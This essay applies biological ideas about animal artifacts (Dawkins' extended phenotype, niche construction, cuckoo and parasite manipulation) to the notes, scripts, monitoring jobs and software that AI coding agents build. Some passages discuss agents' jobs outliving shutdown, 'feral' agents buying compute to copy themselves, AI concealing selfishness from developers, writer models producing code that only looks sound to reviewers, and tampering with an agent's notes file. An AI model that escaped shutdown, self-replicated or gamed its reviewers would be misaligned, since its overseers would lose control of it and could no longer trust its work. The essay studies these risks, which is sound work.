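# Are the things AI agents build part of them? The extended phenotype, niche construction and animal artifacts as models

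## Which of the things an AI agent builds are part of it?

An AI agent is a system in which a trained model chooses and carries out actions over many steps, using tools. Agents that write software leave behind lasting things such as notes, scripts, scheduled jobs and whole applications. Animals also build things, such as beaver dams, termite mounds and spider webs, and biologists have disagreed for decades about whether these structures, or *artifacts*, are part of their builders or of the environment. Few authors have applied those ideas to software, so most of what biology implies about an AI agent's artifacts is untested inference from theory.

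The question still matters in practice. A tester who reports an agent's score needs to know what produced it. A court looking for the cause of a harm needs to know which system acted, and an operator who wants to switch an agent off needs to know what to switch off. All three need a line between the agent and the rest of the world, and engineers have drawn it in quite different places.

### Weights, harness and artifacts

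The word "agent" covers several things joined together. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) repeats a common short definition, that an agent built on a large language model "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model consists of its *weights*, the numbers that are set in training and determine how it behaves. By itself, a language model only turns one text into another, and it keeps no memory between runs.

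The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, files, memory and permissions. It assembles the text the model reads, sends it to the model, and carries out the tool calls the model requests, within limits set by the user. In a coding agent, the tools let the model read and write files and run programs. Harnesses vary a great deal. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. The number of tools the model could call ranged from 0 to 37, and the control logic from a fixed sequence of steps to an elaborate search through candidate repairs. Two agents with identical weights can therefore behave very differently.

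In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model's internal capabilities and the harness that developers supply from a third element, the code that agents create, run, observe, revise and keep while they work. Their examples include regression tests (programs that check whether a change has broken something that used to work), temporary tools and reusable skills. They separate this code from the finished program that a customer asked for. An artifact in the wider sense is any lasting thing an agent has made, including the finished program.

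This division sorts things by origin: training produces the weights, developers write the harness, and the agent makes the artifacts. But a thing's origin doesn't determine whether it is part of the agent. A tool that an agent wrote on Monday may be among the harness's standard tools on Tuesday. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) points out that the model does not determine whether its code survives a restart, passes to copies of the agent or becomes part of the agent at all. Those outcomes depend on the file system, the software that loads components, the deployment script and the human operator.

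### One agent and four artifacts

In a hypothetical case, a small firm that builds websites runs a coding agent, which consists of a commercial model in a harness with access to the firm's files and a rented server. Over several months, the agent makes four things.

- **(a) A notes file.** The agent records the firm's conventions, the faults it has already met and the repairs that failed. The harness puts the file in front of the model at the start of every session, and the agent adds to it as it works.
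- **(b) A helper script.** The script converts a customer's product list from a spreadsheet into the format that a web shop needs. It does nothing until the agent calls it.
- **(c) A monitoring job.** Every few minutes a program on the rented server requests a page from each customer's site and restarts any site that fails to answer. It runs day and night, whether or not the agent has a session open. When the job breaks, the agent logs in and repairs it.
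- **(d) A web shop.** The agent wrote the shop for a customer and handed it over. The customer now hosts it, pays for it and hires other people to change it, and the agent has no further contact with it.

Under Fu and colleagues' definition, the helper script clearly counts as agent-made code, while the web shop is excluded because it is a finished product. The notes file and the monitoring job are harder to classify. The notes file is mostly prose, although Fu and colleagues count configuration files and logs as code when executable systems produce or use them. The agent runs, observes and revises the monitoring job, but the job does nearly all its work while no model is running. Because the case is invented, no source classifies these four items, and any verdict on them is an inference from a given theory's test.

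### Scores, blame and shutdown

The clearest evidence that the boundary matters comes from benchmark scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that, at the highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in a plain harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. At the same effort, it scored 98.6% in a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Its best scores at any effort were 62.7% in the plain harness and 99.9% in the other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect two months earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, also found a large gap.

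Those scores show the effect of the harness. In a third harness, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route-finder, then added rules for combat, a model of the guards' patrols, and finally a program that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize cautions that results from this harness are the "combined performance of the model and its tools", because the people who set the human baseline could not run code. That caution seems fair, but it is hard to apply consistently. Astra also made the notes it kept in the plain harness, and ARC Prize treats the score from that harness as its like-for-like measure of models. Anyone who tested the web firm's agent would have to decide whether to delete its notes file and helper script first, and the score would depend on that choice. Rombaut ran no performance tests, for the related reason that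 a score mixes the contributions of the model and the surrounding software.

Assigning blame raises a different difficulty, because it requires telling agents apart. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out many cheap helper agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. By then the helpers no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent named in the logs. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each AI action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals that the law could reward or penalise directly. They think thick identification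 is much harder, since AI systems lack bodies and can copy, split and merge. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise notes that investigators must find out which system caused a harm and under whose authority it acted, and judges the technical schemes for doing so to be at an early stage.

Artifacts make this worse. Suppose the monitoring job restarts the wrong customer's site while no model is running, and destroys a day's orders. Whether the agent did this, or only something it once made, depends on whether the job is part of the agent. A human firm would be responsible for the loss either way, so thin identification may still work. Thick identification seems more vulnerable, because it requires deciding which lasting unit the job belongs to.

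Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, observes that stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the programs and scheduled work it has started. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) adds that unfinished tool calls and delegated access tokens can also remain. If the web firm closed its agent's last session and cancelled its subscription to the model, the monitoring job would keep restarting websites.

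### Where engineers have drawn the line

A common shorthand equates the agent with the model plus its harness, which puts all four artifacts outside it. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, nearly reverse this. They argue that for a user to be dealing with the same agent next year, a record of the agent's identity, its private memory, and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and tests must persist, while the model, the harness and the host computer can all be replaced. The notes file would then be part of the agent and the weights would not. To show that this can work, Zhao and Zhao moved a running agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and it kept its identity record, memory and task history. This shows that records can survive a change of model, but Zhao and Zhao do not claim that the agent behaves the same way afterwards, and a user who noticed a change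 of character might not agree that it was the same agent.

Xie treats the lack of a fixed boundary around an agent as a problem to solve. If the same model and prompt run in two places, whoever deployed them decides whether that makes one agent or two. The claim that an agent "modifies itself" therefore means nothing definite until someone specifies what counts as the agent. Xie's solution is Dalek, a software system with explicit rules of membership. A new component becomes part of the system once the system has installed it and recorded it in its own description, and copies of the system inherit everything in that description. The language model is one replaceable component. Xie ran each experiment with a live model only once, so the results show that the scheme can work but not how often it would.

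These definitions each serve a purpose. One helps move an agent between computers, and the other helps keep track of its changes. No experiment could show that either is false. But they already borrow terms from biology. Xie applies "genotype" and "phenotype" to Dalek, and *Code Is the Body* (2026) treats a repository of code as a body that an agent's descendants can inherit. Biologists have had to be more exact about such terms because they use them in explanations.

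### Genes, beavers and dams

A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells copy and parents pass to their offspring, and it affects how the offspring's body grows and works. Many genes come in alternative versions, or *alleles*, which occupy the same position on a chromosome. The observable effects of genes make up the *phenotype*. A beaver's phenotype includes its flat tail, its teeth and its habit of gnawing trees, but by the usual definition it includes nothing outside the beaver's body.

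Suppose the beavers in one valley carry two alleles at a single position, one of which gives slightly harder teeth. Beavers with harder teeth fell trees more easily, eat better and on average rear more young, many of which carry the same allele. Over the generations that allele becomes more common and the other becomes rarer. This is *natural selection*, in which inherited differences become more or less common according to their effect on survival and reproduction. Real traits usually depend on many genes and on the environment, but selection works in the same way. An allele competes with the alternatives at its own position, and its success also depends on the animal's other genes.

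The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wanted a term wide enough for things other than genes that might evolve in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives his definition of a *replicator* as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which includes a page on a photocopier. The replicators that matter for selection are those whose own nature affects how many copies are made, as the allele for harder teeth does. According to Dawkins, good replicators last a long time as a lineage of copies and produce many accurate copies. They need not do the copying unaided. A strand of DNA on a glass slide would not be copied, and copying it in a living cell takes a great deal of molecular machinery.

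Dawkins called the beaver itself a *vehicle*, a thing that replicators produce and that helps them multiply by dealing effectively with the world. He did not count the beaver as a replicator, because sexual reproduction breaks up each animal's combination of genes in every generation and because a beaver does not pass on changes to its body. A beaver that chips a tooth, for example, does not have chip-toothed young. The second reason has exceptions, since some changes in how genes operate are inherited without any change in the DNA sequence.

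The dam is harder to place. It is made of branches and mud, has no genes, and did not grow from a beaver's cells. Yet beavers reliably build dams, and the dams change how they live. For Dawkins, the dam can belong to the *extended phenotype*, the effects that genes have outside the body, if it can help those genes spread. Under *niche construction*, the dam and its pond are part of the environment, which beavers change in ways that alter selection on themselves and their neighbours, and which later generations inherit. According to the physiologist J. Scott Turner's idea of the *extended organism*, a structure can work as an organ when its builders use it to regulate conditions, as beavers arguably do when they keep a pond at a steady depth.

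## Dawkins' rule: an artifact counts if it can help the genes behind it to spread

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins argued that a dam counts among the effects of beaver genes. He started from the point that natural selection doesn't act on DNA directly, since a predator meets the whole animal and not its genes. *The Extended Phenotype by Richard Dawkins* (2019), a review of the book, quotes his statement that replicators are "judged by their phenotypic effects". An allele for harder teeth, for example, spreads only because harder teeth are useful. Dawkins then asked why the effects that matter should be limited to the animal's body.

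### From an allele to a house

Dawkins' clear example is the caddis fly, whose larvae live on stream beds and cement small objects into a tube that they carry around like a snail's shell. An allele alters a protein, which affects the growth of the larva's nervous system and therefore how the larva chooses and places its materials. No allele contains a plan of the tube. If the resulting tube protects the larva better than other tubes would, the larva is more likely to survive and breed, and the allele leaves more copies. The web page *The Extended Phenotype* (2000) reproduces Dawkins' conclusion that geneticists should recognise genes for the shape of the house "in precisely the same sense" as genes for the shape of a leg.

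Genes affect both a leg and a house indirectly. They affect a leg through proteins and the growth of many cells, while a house also needs behaviour. *The significance of building behavior in the evolution of animal architecture* draws this contrast between growth and behaviour, and describes behaviour as the link between selection on the builders' genes and the properties of what they build. Behaviour adds steps between the genes and the result, which gives the surroundings more chances to interfere. Selection can still act on an allele as long as the differences it makes to the house affect how many copies the allele leaves.

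Shalizi, in *Not Your Parents' Web of Life* (2000), a review of the book, explains "a gene for house shape" as a statistical claim about causes, not a claim that one gene makes the house. Gene X is "for" trait Y if different versions of X lead to differences in Y, given the other genes and the environment. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith argues in *Genes and Memes* (1982) that it is meaningless to ask whether hair colour is genetic, since hair of any colour requires both genes and an environment. One can only ask why two people's hair differs, and the cause may be an allele or hair dye. Likewise, a biologist who attributes a dam to beaver genes is claiming that, in a certain kind of valley, beavers with one allele tend to build different dams from beavers with another.

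In a passage that Shalizi reproduces, Dawkins gives the example of a mutation that leads a beaver to build a higher dam. If higher dams help the beavers that live behind them, the mutation spreads just as a mutation for a longer tail might. Suppose that an ordinary allele and a high-dam allele each start with half the copies in the valley. Each copy of the ordinary allele leaves an average of one copy in the next generation, while each copy of the high-dam allele leaves 1.1, purely because of the dams. The high-dam allele's share rises to 1.1/2.1, or about 52%, after one generation and to about 72% after ten. If the dams made no difference to survival or breeding, each copy of either allele would leave one copy on average, and their shares would change only by chance, however different the dams looked.

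### Footprints and office buildings

Almost everything an animal does leaves some trace that varies with its genes. An allele that broadens a wading bird's foot also broadens its footprints, but the footprints do nothing to help the allele spread. In *Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended* (2004), a reply to colleagues who wanted to take his idea further, Dawkins reserved the term "extended phenotype" for "candidate adaptations", meaning effects that could benefit the very alleles that make them vary. An adaptation is a feature that natural selection has favoured because of what it does. Beaver dams count as candidates if alleles make them differ and the differences could affect the success of those alleles, even if biologists haven't shown that selection has already shaped dams.

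Under this restriction, a building is not part of its architect's extended phenotype. People often ask Dawkins about this case, and he answers that the success or failure of a building's design does not make the architect's alleles more or less common. This holds even if the building lasts longer than most dams and differs from other buildings partly because of the architect's genes, perhaps through temperament or a gift for spatial reasoning. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) similarly note in *Sex and Death* that computer use did not spread "because users had more children than nonusers".

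So Dawkins excludes buildings because of a fact about how people reproduce. If alleles that improved architects' designs left more copies of themselves through the buildings, he would have to count the buildings.

In *The Gene's-Eye View of Culture*, Baumard, André and colleagues (2023) apply the idea much more broadly, treating make-up, religious rituals and political constitutions as human extended phenotypes. They accept that no gene codes for the contents of *Harry Potter*, but argue that in flexible species selection favours general goals, such as attracting mates or gaining status, and the mental abilities to reach those goals in new ways. Male bowerbirds attract females by building elaborate structures, called bowers, and decorating them with up to several thousand objects. Birds that live near people use plastic chips, coins and rifle shells, which their ancestors never encountered.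 Baumard and colleagues think these bowers are still extended phenotypes, because selection favoured birds that could use whatever would impress a female.

An artifact can plausibly be new to the world and still count. A bower of plastic chips passes Dawkins' test because it affects whether its builder mates, and make-up may pass for the same reason. This makes the bowerbird weaker support for counting an architect's building. It is much less clear that a constitution helps the alleles of the people who drafted it to spread. Their general abilities were useful in the distant past, but that does not show that the constitution helps.

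### Genes and the shape of a burrow

Dawkins argued mainly from principle. In *The Extended Phenotypics Institute* he imagined a research centre, opening in 2032, whose laboratories would study the genetics of animal artifacts. Its scientists look at familiar facts in an unfamiliar way, which is hard to test. But biologists can test particular claims about genes and artifacts, and have already tested one in mice.

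Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013), in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, compared two closely related North American species. The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel to its nest and a second tunnel for escape, while the deer mouse digs a short burrow with no escape tunnel. Both species dug their usual burrows in the laboratory, so differences between their natural habitats could not explain the contrast.

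The researchers then crossed the two species. The first-generation hybrids, which had one set of chromosomes from each species, dug like oldfield mice. The researchers then mated hybrids with deer mice. Each of their young had, at any position on the chromosomes, either two deer-mouse versions or one version from each species, and the mixture differed from one animal to the next. In these mice, a long entrance tunnel did not always go with an escape tunnel. When the researchers compared the animals' DNA with their burrows, they found at least three separate regions of the genome that affected the length of the entrance tunnel, and they linked the escape tunnel to a single region.

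This is good evidence that inherited differences can change the form of an artifact, and even change one part of it without another. But a region of the genome can contain many genes, so the crosses did not identify the alleles responsible. They also did not measure whether mice with escape tunnels survive more often or raise more young. An escape route seems likely to help when a snake enters the burrow, but Dawkins' argument needs separate evidence that the tunnels help the genes behind them to spread.

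### The web is not part of the spider

Dawkins' argument places a dam in the beaver's extended phenotype, but it does not show that the dam is part of the beaver. Maynard Smith says in one sentence that a spider's web "is not part of the spider" and that it is as much part of the phenotype coded for by the spider's genes as the spider itself is. The phenotype is a set of effects that genes have, and the body is only one portion of that set, so a biologist can count webs and dams among the effects without counting them as part of the body. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* treats birds' nests in the same way. A nest can be an extended phenotype, but it is "not part of the organism as we typically recognise it", and field guides to birds do not usually show the nest of every species.

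The vehicle is Dawkins' nearest equivalent to a body. He defines it as something that "houses" its replicators, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*. A beaver houses its genes, but its dam does not. In the last chapter of his book, Dawkins also asked why genes come packaged in organisms at all. According to Maynard Smith, his answer depended on whether a new individual grows from a single cell or from many, since selection can favour genes with interesting effects on development only if it grows from one. Dawkins would not have needed this answer if the extended phenotype had already shown where an organism ends.

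The philosopher Colin McGinn goes further in *The Selfless Machine*. He calls it arbitrary to stop at the animal's outer skin and counts external structures as part of the "survival machine" that genes build. Baumard and colleagues describe cultural products as part of the vehicles that genes build. These may be reasonable ways to use the words, but Dawkins' rule alone doesn't justify them. Under that rule, a gene's effects can include another animal's behaviour, as when a young cuckoo induces a reed warbler to feed it. If everything in an extended phenotype were part of the animal carrying the genes, the warbler's behaviour would be part of the cuckoo.

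The rule also leaves open some senses in which a biologist might ask whether the dam is part of its builder or part of the surroundings. In *The extended phenotype(s)*, Wells contrasts the rule with niche construction, which treats animal artifacts as part of their builders' environment.

### What would play the gene?

An AI agent has no genes, so applying Dawkins' rule to it requires finding something else that is copied, comes in alternative versions, and affects, through the agent's artifacts, how many copies of it are made. Dawkins wrote about organisms, so any conclusion drawn from a particular candidate is an inference.

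The weights are the obvious candidate, because they affect what the agent builds and computers copy them almost perfectly. By comparison, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich's paper on whether natural selection will shape AI, puts the initial error rate in copying DNA at about one in 100,000 units, before proofreading and repair reduce it. Unlike the beaver's chipped tooth, changes that further training makes to the weights appear in every later copy. If the web firm's harness uses one commercial model at a time, competing models are roughly like alleles competing for one position.

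The comparison is weaker over longer periods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dawkins distinguished replicators that could be ancestors of an indefinitely long line of copies, such as the DNA in a hen's egg, from dead-end replicators, such as the DNA in her wing. A model's weights may run on thousands of computers and still be a dead end if the provider retires the model and trains its successor from scratch. Much of the training recipe, meaning the data, code and settings that produced the weights, survives in that case. If the recipe corresponds to the gene, the weights are more like a body that develops from it, and a script written by the agent is an effect one step further away. If the developer instead continues training the old weights, the weights themselves have descendants.

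Prompts, the written instructions that a model receives, are a third possibility. They are short, and people can copy or replace one piece without changing the rest, so a piece of a prompt is more like a single gene than a file of billions of numbers is. Maynard Smith's point about hair applies here. The helper script needed both the weights and the prompt, so it would be a mistake to ask which of the two it is due to. The firm can ask why two scripts differ, and find out by changing the model while keeping the prompt and the rest of the harness fixed, or the other way round.

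If the weights play the role of the gene, Dawkins' rule would make the script part of the phenotype of a commercial model that may be working for thousands of other customers at the same time. The web firm's agent, which wrote the script and has its own notes and permissions, is at most one vehicle for those weights.

### Recognising a model by its code

An AI version of the mouse experiment would test whether different weights produce different artifacts. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Cherif and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program's style reveals which model wrote it. They gathered 32,000 C programs written by eight models and trained a classifier to identify the model behind each. Choosing among five leading models, the classifier was right 95.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. It also distinguished programs by two closely related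 OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, 97.6% of the time.

So models do write recognisable code, at least in programs of this kind. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the code of an agent that revises a large project for months might be harder to recognise, because it has to fit in with code that other people and models have written. A more serious limitation is that a classifier can identify a model's code from habits of naming, layout or commenting that make no difference to how well a program works. Such habits are like the wading bird's footprints, because selection would need differences that affect how many copies people make of the weights.

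### Commissions, children and copies

Here AI models are unlike architects. A successful architect gets more commissions but does not have more children as a result, so the quality of the buildings does not affect the spread of the architect's alleles. When a successful model gets more work, its provider runs more copies of the weights to meet the demand. The quality of what a model builds can therefore affect how widely the model spreads. How large this effect is remains an open question. Answering it would take data on why customers change models, because price, contracts and advertising matter too. A good program helps the weights spread only if somebody notices that it is good and pays for more work from the same model.

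The people who notice and pay are central to Boudry and Friederich's argument. They were answering the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and tend to make them selfish. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variations lead to different rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring inherit those variations. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet these minimal conditions. But so do dogs, and many breeders have favoured meek and obedient ones. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks' conclusion requires selection that nobody guides.

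They propose domestication as the better comparison. Biologists commonly call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction, and by that standard AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. Their example is that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. They add that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since a military that bred AI systems for lethality would also have domesticated them.

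Boudry and Friederich also give reasons besides human choice for placing AI far from the typical biological case. Engineers introduce changes deliberately and may replace a whole design at once. Companies also adopt one another's techniques, which tangles the lines of descent and makes it harder to treat weights as genes. If one model builds excellent web shops and a rival company copies its training method, the rival's weights benefit from the original model's success. It would be more accurate to say that part of the training method has spread than that the weights have.

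Competition between companies might still select for traits that no individual customer wants. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines competed for passengers who cared about safety, and flying became safer. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation because it has a much wider range of uses and its workings are harder to understand, but they point out that people bred animals for centuries without knowing anything about DNA. Another objection is that a capable system might learn what its developers select for and conceal its selfishness. They reply that the system would have to be selfish already, and they say this takes for granted what natural selection was supposed to explain. That seems right as a reply to Hendrycks, although, as they acknowledge, a system that became selfish for some other reason could still be dangerous.

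Boudry and Friederich's most relevant example for artifacts is the cocker spaniel. One could say that spaniel genes manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears that people find irresistible. Boudry and Friederich consider this description misleading, though not strictly wrong, because the breeders' taste already explains the ears. Similarly, if customers choose models that write reliable programs, their preferences explain most of why those models spread, and describing the weights as pursuing their own spread adds little.

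But a spaniel's ears are still part of its phenotype, however we explain them. The silkworm's cocoon is the equivalent case for something an animal makes. People unwind cocoons for silk, and breeders can choose which moths to breed from by looking at the cocoons of their family line. An allele for a better cocoon can thus spread because the cocoon is useful to people. Dawkins includes the artificial selection of silkworm cocoons among the projects of his imagined institute, alongside the genetics of spider webs and caddis larvae's fishing nets. Human choice therefore does not seem to disqualify an artifact. A program that a model writes for a paying customer resembles a cocoon more than a dam, and it could qualify for the same reason.

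Boudry and Friederich describe how AI systems could become more like wild animals. They call systems "feral" if they copy themselves without human supervision, and agree with Hendrycks that competition between such systems would be dangerous. Suppose that an agent earned money from web shops it had built and spent it on computers to run slightly varied copies of its own weights. The variants that built more profitable shops would multiply without anyone choosing them. The shops would then help the weights to spread, much as dams help beaver alleles to spread. Even so, Boudry and Friederich think that highly capable systems might plan their own development, in which case selection would again be by design.

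### The rule applied to four artifacts

If the weights play the role of the gene, an artifact passes Dawkins' rule when different weights would have produced a different artifact and the difference could affect how widely those weights spread. The location and owner of the web firm's four artifacts don't affect whether they pass.

The notes file easily meets the first demand, since models will differ in what they record. Good notes may also improve the agent's work enough that the firm keeps paying for the same model. Yet they might help a replacement almost as much. Zhao and Zhao moved an agent from Codex to Claude with its memory, and the web firm could move its notes file in the same way. An allele gains no advantage over its rivals from an artifact that helps them equally. The notes file can count only if it gives an advantage to the model that wrote it, perhaps because the entries suit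 that model's way of working.

The helper script may not count at all. Converting a spreadsheet is routine, and if every competing model would have written a working script, the remaining differences between scripts are like footprints and don't affect which model is kept. The script could count if the product lists are awkward enough that some models fail. A firm that kept the model whose script worked would then be selecting on the script, as a silk producer selects on the cocoon.

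The monitoring job could affect copying in either direction. If it runs for months without trouble, the firm might give the model more work. If it often breaks, the agent has to come back to repair it, and every repair uses the model. Under a contract that charges by use, a mediocre job could therefore lead to more use of the weights than a good one, though the firm would presumably lose patience eventually. The monitoring job is a candidate, but we would need information about the firm's spending to tell whether reliability or fragility helped the weights more.

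The web shop is the furthest of the four from the agent, but it may fit Dawkins' rule best. The customer pays for it and judges it, as buyers judge silk. If the customer is pleased and sends the firm more business, the firm may buy more of the model's time. But other people may later change the shop, so the customer may praise or blame work that the model did not do. The customer may also not know which model the firm used, and the firm may credit its own staff. The firm could test whether the choice of model affects the result by giving two models the same commission in the same harness. To find out whether the shop helps the weights spread, it would have to trace how the customer's opinion affects the next contract for a model.

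## Artifacts with several makers

Most software has more than one maker. Several people and models may have worked on the web shop before the agent hands it over, and people may alter it afterwards. Dawkins' rule can deal with such cases because he did not limit the extended phenotype to things that animals build. He also included a gene's effects on another animal's body or behaviour, whether the gene acts from inside, as a parasite's genes do, or from a distance, as a cuckoo chick's genes do.

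### Thick shells and begging calls

Many flukes, which are parasitic flatworms, spend part of their lives inside a snail. Some parasites make snails grow unusually thick shells. A thick shell protects both the snail and the parasite, but it takes resources that the snail could have used to reproduce. According to a commercial summary of *The Extended Phenotype*, this happens because the parasite's reproduction does not depend on the snail's. If one fluke allele leads to thicker shells than another, and flukes in thicker shells leave more young, that allele will spread. By Dawkins' rule, shell thickness is then part of the fluke's phenotype, even though the snail's cells make the shell.

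It is hard to show that this happens in a particular case. Lagrue et al. (2007) found that infected snails of one species differed from uninfected ones in size, shell shape and spines. But Poulin and Thomas (1999) point out that a changed body may be the host's own defence, helping it eliminate or outlast the parasite. Unusual animals may also have been easier to infect in the first place, which only experimental infections can rule out. Even then, researchers would need to show that fluke genes were responsible, perhaps by infecting closely related snails with different strains of fluke and comparing the shells.

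A cuckoo chick hatches in another bird's nest, pushes out the other eggs and chicks, and gets the foster parents to feed it. It has to influence them through what they see and hear. Spurrett's *The Extended Cuckoo* describes several experiments on this. In Spain, rufous bush chats brought more food to their own chicks when experimenters dyed the chicks' mouths orange, the colour of a cuckoo chick's mouth there. The dye made no difference to reed warblers in England, but they brought more food when they heard recordings of a cuckoo chick's calls, whatever was in the nest. The calls come so fast that they may sound like a whole brood. These experiments show which signals the foster parents respond to, but not which cuckoo alleles alter the signals.

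Dawkins saw no good reason to deny that cuckoo genes have effects in a reed warbler's body. According to his "central theorem" of the extended phenotype, animals tend to behave in whatever way best preserves the genes "for" that behaviour, even when another animal carries them. When a warbler feeds a cuckoo chick, some of the genes for that behaviour are in the chick. But the warbler's genes also affect its behaviour, and hosts that resist cuckoos leave more young. The theorem does not predict which genes will prevail when two animals' genes influence the same behaviour in different directions.

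### One trait, two sets of genes

How much food a cuckoo chick gets depends on how it begs and how readily the warbler responds. Biologists call such a trait a *joint phenotype*. *Long‐term evolutionary conflict, Sisyphean arms races, and power in Fisher's geometric model* defines it as z = f(x, y), where x is a trait of one party, y is a trait of the other, and z is the shared outcome.

*Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance*, an article on plant breeding, includes a rule for how such a trait evolves in the simplest case, where the two species' contributions add together. For each species, one multiplies the genetic variation that affects the trait by the strength of selection on the trait in that species, then adds the two results. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that cuckoos have a genetic variation of 4 and selection for more feeding with a strength of 0.1, while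 warblers have a variation of 1 and selection for less feeding with a strength of 0.3. The expected change is 0.4 − 0.3, or 0.1 in the cuckoos' favour. Cuckoo chicks get more food over time, even though selection on the warblers is three times as strong, because the warblers have less genetic variation.

This rule applies equally to both species, so it gives no reason to call the feeding the phenotype of one and not the other. Dawkins' imagined scientists in *The Extended Phenotypics Institute* are likewise "as nearly as possible indifferent" to which organism a gene comes from.

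Animals of the same species can also have conflicting effects on one artifact. Baumard and colleagues describe male bowerbirds that steal decorations from rivals and wreck their bowers. When experimenters gave some males extra berries, rivals destroyed those males' bowers more often. Males offered free decorations don't display more than usual. The finished bower therefore depends partly on what the builder's neighbours will tolerate.

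### Tampering with outside help

Dawkins considered two ways for one animal's genes to influence a second animal's behaviour, through the second animal's senses or from inside its body. Spurrett adds a third, which is to alter things outside the body that the second animal relies on to remember or work something out. He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that some thinking takes place outside the head. For example, a navigator can find a ship's speed by drawing a straight line across three printed scales instead of doing the division. Someone who altered the scales would change the navigator's answer without interfering with the navigator's eyes or brain.

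Spurrett's first example is an imaginary reed warbler that puts a marker in its nest after each feeding trip and stops for the day when there are three. A cuckoo chick that threw out markers would get more food without begging any harder. Something similar happens with some real spiders. A web carries vibrations to its owner, which adjusts the tension of the threads according to how hungry it is and where it has caught prey before. Certain jumping spiders hunt the owners by shaking their webs. They make some vibrations that provoke small spiders to attack and others that bring large spiders over to inspect rather than attack.

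Spurrett generalizes from such cases, predicting that a form of manipulation will probably occur if it brings its producer a net benefit and some process of selection can find it. The producer can be a company as well as a gene, since a company can search for ways to manipulate its customers by trying out versions of a product on them. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett use the title phrase for outside support that exploits the person relying on it and serves somebody else.

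The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that people often tamper with shared resources. He accepts that someone might alter one person's notebook, but an underground map has many copies, and passengers consult them at unpredictable times, so changing maps would be a poor way to mislead a particular passenger. Spurrett replies that a ship may carry only one chart, and that the owner of a casino or a phone app controls the whole environment its users face. This is a good answer to the claim that sharing always protects people. Spurrett's own prediction is hard to test, though, because if a manipulation never appears, one can always say that it took too much effort or that selection could not produce it.

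Spurrett does not apply his argument to AI agents, but they seem to fit it better than reed warblers do. The web firm's model depends on its notes file to know what happened before. Anyone who can edit that file can alter what the agent does without changing the model's weights. Sterelny's protection would not help much, since there is probably only one working copy of the notes.

### A change with four contributors

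Suppose the firm still controls the web shop, and an employee asks the agent to add discount codes. The agent's model writes the change, a model from another company reviews it and requests a correction, and an engineer merges it into the shop's code. No source applies the idea of a joint phenotype to a case like this, so the conclusion here is an inference, which again treats the weights as the gene.

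Dawkins' rule can be applied to each contributor separately. A different employee might have asked for free delivery instead, and a different engineer might have rejected the change. But the discount codes don't make either person's alleles more common, so both are in the same position as the architect. They act more like the silk producer, who chooses among cocoons. Both models can pass the whole test, because the firm may keep or drop either of them depending on how the work turns out. The merged change could therefore be a joint phenotype of two sets of weights, with people doing the selecting.

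It may be impossible to say how much of the change is due to each model. Imagine that the firm tries two writing models, A and B, with two reviewing models, C and D. It counts the faults that remain in every hundred merged changes:

| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 10 | 5 |
| Writer B | 6 | 5 |

Replacing writer A with writer B removes four faults when C is the reviewer but none when D is, perhaps because D already catches the extra mistakes that A makes. So no fixed share of the faults is due to the writer. Whether the difference between A and B can affect how widely each spreads depends on which reviewer the firm uses, even if the firm's records list only the writer.

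The two models may also spread for different reasons. The firm might keep a writer whose changes pass review quickly and a reviewer that catches faults. The reviewer's approval would then resemble the warbler's feeding, as one party's behaviour that the other's output affects. If firms keep dropping writers whose changes fail review, the remaining writers will be those whose code is sound or only looks sound to reviewers. If it only looks sound, the approval would be part of the writer's extended phenotype.

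The severity of this conflict would depend on the state of the code. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* (2023) presents a model in which two parties control one trait and each has its own ideal form of it. The intensity of the conflict is the probability that the next beneficial mutation helps only the party that controls it. A first draft full of bugs is far from both AI models' ideals, so nearly any repair suits both. Disagreement becomes more likely once the code works and the only question left is how much more to check it.

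The firm could reduce the conflict by renewing both models' contracts according to how well its finished shops worked, because the same code would then help both sets of weights to spread. Similarly, when a parasite reproduces only if its host does, as happens in some beetles, the relationship can become a partnership.

### Messages that change what other agents do

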